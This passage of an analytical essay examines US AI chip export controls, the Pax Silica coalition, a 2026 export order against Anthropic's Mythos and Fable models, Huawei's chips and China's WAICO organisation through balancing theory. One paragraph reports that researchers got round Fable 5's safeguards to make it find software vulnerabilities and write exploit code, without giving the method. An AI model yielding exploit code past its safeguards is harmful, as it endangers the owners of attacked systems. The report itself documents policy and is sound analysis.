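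The 2023 rules kept the licence requirement for all of China (National Law Review, 2023). They also covered more goods and more destinations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). The new destinations included Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Washington had no major dispute with most of these countries, but officials feared that chips sold there would end up in China. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. Squire Patton Boggs (*The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*) thought the change would close loopholes, though the bureau still allowed limited exports to less advanced chip factories.

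This resembles Huntington's contest of "buildup versus hold-down", with China building and the United States trying to prevent it. But until the end of 2024 the controls gave most other countries little to respond to, because a company in Brazil or Indonesia, for example, could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford without the US government's permission.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025, was due to change that. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* describes how the rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies would keep easy access to chips. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most other countries would need licences and face a national quota, which Orrick's *New Export Controls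 on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) called "an unprecedented step". The usual quota was about 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or some 50,000 H100s.

The rule also put export controls on model weights for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the control applied to closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It did not cover published weights, and it made an exception for allies.

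This policy came closer to Huntington's map than any other American AI policy. Fifteen of the eighteen allies were Western, and the others were Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But culture explains the list poorly. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips and memory, which is reason enough to include them. Meanwhile, four Western countries, Poland, Portugal, Austria and Switzerland, were in the quota group with India and Brazil. Poland was left out of the allied group even though it had been in NATO since 1999.

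The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and several partner governments had protested. The Commerce Department justified the decision by saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Officials promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one, and in the meantime exporters could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied.

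The administration also became more willing to allow chip sales to China. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on some chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Under the conditions listed in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to customers in the United States, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers so that prohibited parties could not use the chips remotely.

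### Pax Silica and what its members get

By then Washington had also begun to recruit partners. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The *Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), as published by Japan's foreign ministry, affirms a commitment to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security", which is vague enough for nearly any government to sign.

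Pax Silica is also non-binding. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that the European Commission checked this with the State Department before joining. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America describes the design as hub-and-spoke. Each partner signs the common declaration but makes its practical arrangements with Washington, which can then draw on that partner's strengths. This gives the United States more bargaining power than a treaty among equals would, because no partner has a vote on what Washington does.

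In June 2026, 35 countries signed a second text, the AI Opportunity Statement. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that they committed to "pro-innovation" regulation and to cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, and agreed to explore exporting AI systems together and to widen access to compute. The two lists of signatories differ. Estonia, for instance, signed the AI text but joined the coalition only as an observer, according to *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

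What does a member get? Bean thought in the summer of 2026 that there had been "few tangible outcomes to date". He listed these projects:

- the Foundry School Initiative with Stanford University, which is meant to provide courses for training AI talent around the world;
- Pax Pass, a customs project that will start in Panama and give approved shippers faster clearance;
- a proposed industrial park of 40,000 acres in the Philippines;
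- a fund that would combine money from SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates.

The fund is an unusual benefit because the partners would pay for it. They might gain from the investments, but at this stage members were offering capital and minerals in the hope of better treatment. The arrangement does not entitle them to buy chips or use models. Bean himself warned that it would undercut the coalition if partners saw no clear benefits.

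The American AI Exports Program, a separate scheme, comes closer to a direct offer. It helps firms sell foreign governments what officials call the American AI stack, a package of chips, data centres, models and applications. At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced that the programme would be open to partner countries' own leading firms (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The package appeals most to governments that want AI quickly and do not mind who supplies it, while others would want to know whether Washington could later switch part of it off.

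### The directive of 12 June 2026

Washington answered four months later. Anthropic, an American company, had built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April the company gave a small group of companies and agencies access so that they could repair their own systems, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two products built on the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

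Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it has been doing freely. The department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China, according to Just Security. This one was far broader, requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, as the law firm Mayer Brown reported in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

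The government's order took effect at once and required Anthropic to exclude only foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way round Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It tested less capable models, and several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order denied Britain and Japan something a Chinese supplier could already provide.

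Mayer Brown's lawyers found the legal basis novel in two respects. The Commerce Department had never treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export if the foreigner received no code or technology, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The letter relied on a law about emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The regulation covers specified countries such as China and Russia, and nobody had used it to require a licence for every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

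Allied governments lost access they had been negotiating for. Anthropic offered the European Union use of Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Cyber defenders in partner countries also lost access. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They conclude that a producing state can withdraw access in days and "without regard to alliances". The practical loss was limited because the order left Anthropic's older models alone and lasted less than three weeks. But a ministry planning to defend its power grid with such a model would have learned that it could lose the model without warning.

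Access returned in stages, with Americans first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement, for Mythos 5 only. All of these partners were American, according to Chatham House. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. By then Mythos 5 was available again to some American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government.

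Allies still could not count on access to American models after the licence requirement ended. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without any published order. In September, Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, though similar American bodies received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic made that decision itself and broke no promise to Britain, but the result for British officials is much the same as if the US government had made it.

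### Europe signs during the ban

The European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 23 June, eleven days after the order and a week before it ended, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026). Two days later, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who designed the coalition, presented the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington to an audience that included foreign delegates, most of whom the law then barred from using Fable 5. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports that he said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

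The EU had all but decided to join Pax Silica before Lutnick wrote his letter. EU ambassadors had approved the accession on 3 June, and ministers were to adopt the decision formally on 8 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The signature therefore shows at most that the order did not alarm the Commission enough to make it reverse a decision that imposed no obligations on it, not that Europeans ignored the threat or gave in to it.

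Before the order, European governments had also disagreed about joining. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in favour. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France was the loudest sceptic and that French officials portrayed the coalition as an attempt to colonise Europe. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) instead presents membership as a contribution to the EU's own "tech sovereignty". The declaration is loose enough to allow both readings. A country can sign it to buy American chips while building industries that would reduce its need for them.

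Helberg did not regard the ban as inconsistent with the coalition. He told the same meeting that officials were releasing advanced models carefully so that attackers would not harm "friends and partners". That explanation is reasonable, since Mythos can be used to break into a friend's systems, but it doesn't explain why British and Dutch cyber defenders had to go without the model. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, published by Brookings, makes a related objection on commercial grounds, that a government cannot export the full American stack while refusing foreigners its best models.

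The order is potentially a good test of Walt's theory, because American capabilities were the same on 13 June as on 11 June and only beliefs about American intentions could have changed. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that several allies responded by calling for AI of their own. Such calls are easy to make, so spending on domestic models or a search for suppliers outside the United States would be much better evidence that the order had frightened anyone.

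### Rented compute and the five countries

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals mainly with a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Norway and train its models over the internet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes this gap by regulating the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. (The rule uses "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term.) A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. The bureau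 exempts systems that recommend goods or posts to users, which it considers less dangerous. Because the requirement applies to hardware, the bureau does not have to rely on the June letter's doubtful claim that remote use of a product is itself an export.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A Norwegian data centre could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence, but not 1,000. The largest developers train their models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the threshold also covers Chinese customers that use far less computing power than they do. Operators cannot avoid the licence requirement by dividing a customer's work among several sites if the sites run as one network. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get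 a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The second part of the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the bureau says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". No licence is needed if the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. Whether or not this was intended, the exemption makes it easier for these countries to host American-owned compute than to own compute themselves.

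The text also contains a threat to governments. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Earlier rules mostly punished companies, but under this one a government has to consider what Washington might do to its trade in general if local police do not look hard enough for smuggled chips. In Walt's terms, that is a reason to think worse of American intentions, though a government may also decide that enforcing the rule is easiest.

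Singapore's inclusion on the list of places where chips are diverted is especially awkward because it had been a founding signatory of Pax Silica eleven months earlier. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, reports that the rule followed leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. This gave some ground for including Singapore, but the requirement also applies to honest Singaporean buyers, despite the country's membership of the coalition.

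### Whether the regime is Western

Few of these measures follow the line between the West and the Rest. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were founders of Pax Silica, and India, the Philippines, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan have since joined. Canada, which is Western and an American ally, had still not joined by mid-2026. The June order treated Canadians the same as Chinese or Iranian citizens, which nobody would expect from any division of the world into civilisations.

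A better argument for the word "Western" is that members accept Western ideas about open markets and private enterprise along with the chips. Helberg presents the coalition as standing for "innovation sovereignty", according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*. He contrasts this with the "digital sovereignty" that some international forums promote, which he thinks risks leading to "synchronized mediocrity". By "innovation sovereignty" he seems to mean that a country becomes independent by building and selling things that others need, and by "digital sovereignty" that it tries to control the technology within its borders.

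The best-known advocates of digital sovereignty include the European Union and France. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that Helberg has also promised to "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", and many American officials see European technology law in those terms. The ideological quarrel is thus largely within the West. This is a problem for Huntington's concept of band-wagoning, which requires a state to adopt Western values and institutions. A government that copies the EU's AI Act moves towards Europe and away from Washington, and one that follows the AI Opportunity Statement may do the reverse, so it is unclear which of them has joined the West.

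American officials have put less weight on shared values. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes a White House that judges allies by how they help the United States win the AI race. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds that the administration chose Pax Silica's members more for their capabilities, and dealt with them more transactionally, than the Biden administration had. A regime run this way is more accurately called American than Western, because it offers a good deal to a state that has minerals, money or factories but little to one that wants to be Western.

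### One regime or several decisions

It is doubtful whether the policy amounts to a regime at all. Every version after October 2022 has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, even with the easing of January 2026. The treatment of other countries has been much less consistent, as the table shows. The table's last column covers a local buyer with no American or Chinese parent company.

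| Country | Treatment under the AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Pax Silica by mid-2026 | Licence for advanced chips after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Exempt ally | Member | Not required |
| Canada | Exempt ally | Outside | Not required |
| India | Quota | Member | Not required |
| Singapore | Quota | Founding member | Required, new |
| United Arab Emirates | Quota | Member | Required since 2023 |
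| Kazakhstan | Quota | Member | Required since 2023 |
| Brazil | Quota | Outside | Required, new |
| China | Refusal expected | Outside | Required since 2022 |

Joining Pax Silica does not exempt a government from the licence requirement. The last two columns show this, since three members on this list need licences and Canada does not. A defender of the policy could explain the mismatch by saying that the two instruments have different purposes, because Pax Silica secures supplies for the United States while the licences keep chips from China. That position is coherent, and the State Department took it in June when it told The National that dominance and protection were "not mutually exclusive".

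Policymaking has also been unsteady. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but according to its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. Goujon and Reynolds describe two camps with influence over President Trump. One wants tight controls while the American lead in compute is large, and the other wants to sell to China because it believes this will keep Chinese firms dependent.

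They estimate how each course would change the ratio of compute in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforces its controls strictly, the ratio would rise from 6 to 12 in 2027, and by 2030 it could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending on how many chips China makes. If Washington bargains with Beijing instead, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to 5 or 3 by 2030. They think the most likely outcome is a "muddled path" between the two.

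These figures suggest that by 2030 China's factories may matter as much as American policy, since the ratio is the same under strict enforcement with strong Chinese production as under bargaining with weak production. Other governments have to plan under the same uncertainty. A data centre takes a year or more to build and its chips last several years, but American policy on who may buy chips has changed at least three times since January 2025. A government might reasonably accept whatever terms Washington offers and also look for a second supplier.

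## China's chips and its rival organisation

China has more reason than any other country to want a second supplier, because every version of American policy since 2022 has restricted what it can buy. It is trying to become that supplier itself. Huntington, Waltz and Walt would all expect this, so the case is mainly useful for showing what balancing in AI involves and how far it can succeed. If China cannot reduce American power over AI, smaller countries have little hope of doing so.

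### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. It wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Developers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips, so a company that switches to Ascend has to redo some of that work. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months and admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

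Demand for Chinese chips is strong at home. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei's revenue from AI chips could reach $12 billion in 2026, at least 60 per cent more than in 2025. Chinese companies together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

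The effort looks much smaller on a world scale. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. This is compatible with the sales figures, which count chips sold in China without adjusting for how powerful each one is. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, testified in June 2026 that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged Nvidia's H100 of 2022. He estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thought the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. Feith supports the controls and credits them with much of this gap, but Epoch's estimates of total output also show Huawei far behind.

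Huawei's immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory, which Washington added to its controls in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, and that growing Chinese production will narrow this to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte, and that advantage should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times by then. Epoch therefore thinks Huawei's computing output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 without foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, giving it about as much memory as Nvidia, it would produce only a ninth as much compute.

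The second gap comes from manufacturing. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, because the Netherlands does not let ASML, the only company that makes them, sell them to China. Huawei hopes to get around this with a design called LogicFolding, which stacks circuits vertically to fit more on a chip. The first Ascend chip to use it will not arrive until 2030.

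China's existing stock of compute is small too. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That share, which had been falling, includes the Nvidia chips they had bought. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. These figures exclude any computing power that Chinese companies rent.

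### Refusing chips that Washington allows

Despite having so little compute, China has not bought every American chip it legally could. In July 2025 Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market. China's internet regulator promptly summoned the company to explain supposed security flaws, and officials discouraged firms from buying the chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just said on television that such sales were meant to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which probably made Beijing more reluctant. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much better chip. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing took several months to let Chinese companies order it, and then only for specific institutions and applications.

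These refusals are better evidence of balancing than Huawei's sales are, because Beijing gave up some computing power so that Huawei and its domestic competitors would have customers. A government that only wanted good AI quickly would have taken the H200s. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* explains that steady demand in a protected home market lets firms cut their costs, fund research and justify building more factories.

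Keeping out foreign chips that are available to buy is also a sign of isolation, but officials in Beijing do not seem to think that an H200 carries Western values. They treat chatbots differently. China blocks ChatGPT, and since 2023 its rules have required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". China therefore isolates itself from American chatbots for roughly the reason Huntington gave, and restricts American chips to balance. His phrase "one or a combination" allows for both responses, but it also makes his prediction less specific.

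### Rare earths as a counter-threat

China also supplies raw materials that the Americans need. In the same Rhodium report, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) divide the AI industry into eight layers and judge who leads in each. They rate semiconductors "G7+ dominant" (the G7+ is the large Western economies and their partners) and critical raw materials "China dominant". These materials include rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths.

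Beijing had already retaliated against chip controls by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned the export to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons but are not rare earths. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some car factories in America and Europe soon ran short and stopped work.

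In October 2025, China announced a much wider system of export controls modelled on American practice. A company anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, and officials would have reviewed exports for use in advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in South Korea. China then suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States did the same with a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it.

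China thus won a concession with its minerals that it had not won with its chips. The threat still has some force, since Rhodium Group lists fear of Chinese retaliation among the reasons Washington may not fully commit to strict enforcement. But it has only limited the spread of American controls and did not persuade Washington to sell China its best chips. It will weaken as other countries open mines and refineries.

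The October rules would also have applied to Japanese and German companies, which had done nothing to provoke them. According to Walt's theory, this should have made the Japanese and German governments think worse of China's intentions. Pax Silica, which covers minerals as well as chips, followed two months later. Washington had other reasons to launch it, but the Chinese rules must have made it easier to recruit members.

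China was using a monopoly it already had, so none of this is quite balancing in the sense of building strength or combining with others. Pape's soft balancing comes closest, since it includes economic measures. Walt's remark that aid gives a supplier leverage only when the supplier has a monopoly also fits, though he was thinking of a superpower's friends and Beijing used its leverage on a rival.

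### Whether China can catch up

Rhodium Group's estimates of the American lead in compute give some idea of what Chinese chip production could achieve. They use two scenarios for American policy, each with two outcomes depending on how fast that production grows. The transactional scenario assumes Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. The strict scenario assumes the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s.

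| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

China does not catch up in any of them. If successful balancing means matching the United States in compute, China will not have achieved it by 2030 on these estimates.

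A more modest aim for China is to make American policy matter less, which looks more achievable on the table's figures. If Chinese production grows slowly, Washington can raise its lead from 5 times to 17 times through strict enforcement, but if production grows fast, it can raise it only from 3 times to 5 times. China would still be behind, but American officials would gain much less by cutting it off. The estimates are rounded and depend on guesses about factories that don't yet exist, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

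The smallest gap in the table may not be the best outcome for Beijing, because in the transactional scenario American companies own part of the compute available to Chinese firms, and Washington could withdraw it. The United States may have less power with a lead of 5 times over a China that owns its chips than with a lead of 3 times over a China that rents many of them. This is presumably why Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 even though it needed the compute.

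Epoch's figures for memory suggest that China's production will grow slowly until at least 2028. Whether that is too late depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think that the first country to fully automate this process could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States has limited time to use its advantage in compute. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others expect it to be an ordinary step in the technology's development. If Anthropic's side is right, a 12-fold American lead in 2027 could prove decisive before China's new factories make much difference. The figures for 2030 and later matter more if Huang's side is right, and China's patience then looks sensible.

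Goujon and colleagues rate China and the G7+ countries as equal in AI models, despite the gap in chips. One explanation is that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose reasoning closely resembled that of OpenAI's o1, without access to the most advanced chips. Another explanation is that Chinese developers use more American compute than ownership figures suggest, in which case their good models result partly from the dependence that Beijing wants to end.

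### How WAICO began

Internal balancing is expensive for China but doesn't require anyone else's consent, whereas external balancing requires partners. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

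For nearly a year, no government announced that it would join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement establishing it. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended.

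The signing came two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on foreign use of Anthropic's best models. The ban probably did not prompt the treaty, since China had proposed it a year before and governments rarely settle a treaty in a month. But the ban may have made some governments happier to sign.

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam then signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, WAICO had 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify it, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

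### What members agree to

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching supply with demand among its members, helping them build their skills, coordinating their strategies, rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source software. It is also meant to work with the United Nations on global rules.

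A Council of all the members makes decisions, supported by a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council must first seek consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 states were members, 26 would make a quorum, and if only those 26 voted, 18 could overrule the other eight. These rules give China no veto, so they offer members more than Washington has offered its partners in Pax Silica.

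The agreement comes into force after only three ratifications, so two more would start the organisation. Magliveras worries that if other states are slow to ratify, two of the three members could form a quorum, and WAICO would amount to an arrangement between a couple of states. He also thinks its future would be in doubt if membership then failed to grow.

WAICO members' firmest obligation is to pay an annual contribution, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's and possibly adjusted for their wealth. Companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. To leave, a member must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes. In Magliveras's account, members have no obligation to buy Chinese chips, refuse American ones or help another member that loses access to them.

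### Whether WAICO is a balancing coalition

WAICO is plainly not a balancing alliance by the usual standard, since it excludes military AI and doesn't promise defence. That standard may be too strict. A coalition against American control of AI would not need to promise troops, but one would expect it to share chips, because Washington can withhold them. WAICO doesn't share chips, and China could hardly offer them while Huawei cannot meet demand at home. A weak state that fears Washington can therefore download Chinese models, but it has no partner to balance with in advanced hardware. While the chip shortage lasts, China's weakness in building its own capacity (internal balancing) also limits its ability to balance through alliances (external balancing).

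WAICO does pool rule-making, and some evidence suggests that Beijing means to use it against American policy. The agreement calls for a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI, wording that suits China's complaints about export controls. In a speech the day after the signing, Xi argued that no single country should monopolise the technology. A Chinese position paper released a week later said every country has the right to choose its own path of technological development, and officials took it to a UN meeting on information security. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, treats this idea of "digital sovereignty" as the doctrine behind the organisation.

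WAICO looks like soft balancing by China, but it is much less clear that the other members are balancing, and Brooks and Wohlforth's objection applies fully to them. The Foreign Ministry spokesman described WAICO's focus as practical cooperation and training for Global South countries, which a government might want without any quarrel with the United States. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. A country that pays modest dues for access to courses and a seat on the Council takes little risk.

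Stanciuc reports that Washington was drafting a letter in August telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. American officials evidently regard WAICO as a rival bloc. They could help make it one, because a state that stayed after such a warning would have given something up to do so. Its membership would then be better evidence of balancing than it is now.

WAICO might also become more important through technical standards. Magliveras points out that nobody at the United Nations is discussing a treaty to regulate AI, which leaves room for another body to write rules that the UN might later adopt. If WAICO's members adopted standards that favoured Ascend chips, Huawei would gain the foreign demand it needs to expand, and WAICO would strengthen China rather than just host discussions. There is no sign of this yet, and Huawei would first have to produce enough chips to sell.

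### Provoked or planned

Many critics of the American controls believe the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and suggests that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* reports that opponents of broad controls warn they may speed up Chinese self-reliance and weaken American firms, while supporters think limiting China's access is prudent, even as the drawbacks grow, because advanced compute could affect the future military balance.

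On the other reading, Beijing had decided on self-reliance long before the American restrictions. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. A year later, its *Made in China 2025* plan set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials within a decade. Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States put the company on its export blacklist and four years before the first broad controls on AI chips.

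These dates are hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls started the policy. But despite the policy, Chinese AI companies went on buying from Nvidia, which had about 95 per cent of the market in 2021, according to a statement Huang made in 2025. He was arguing that the controls had backfired, so he had a reason to choose a high figure. Huawei had chips to sell before 2022, but it lacked customers who would accept a worse product until the controls took effect. It seems most likely that without the controls, Beijing would still have pursued domestic chips, but Chinese companies would have bought far fewer of them.

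If China would have built its own chips whatever the United States did, Waltz is right that states offset superior power as such. The 2015 plan also fits Huntington's picture of a society that modernises to compete with the West. If Chinese policy hardened because of American actions, that supports Walt.

China's response when Washington relaxed the controls should help decide between these explanations. If restrictions alone drove China's pursuit of self-reliance, it should have softened after Trump allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200. Instead Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and limited orders for the H200. This is evidence against provocation as the whole explanation, but weaker evidence against Walt's, because perceptions of intentions need not improve when a policy does. The Trump administration had stopped H20 sales in April 2025, three months before allowing them again,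 and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the next permission would not last either. The Cipher Brief reports a warning that conditional sales could backfire as badly as bans, because American companies might end up financing the Chinese AI that replaces them. If China pursues self-reliance whether Washington restricts sales or allows them, US export policy does not explain much of it.

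### Chinese demand for American compute

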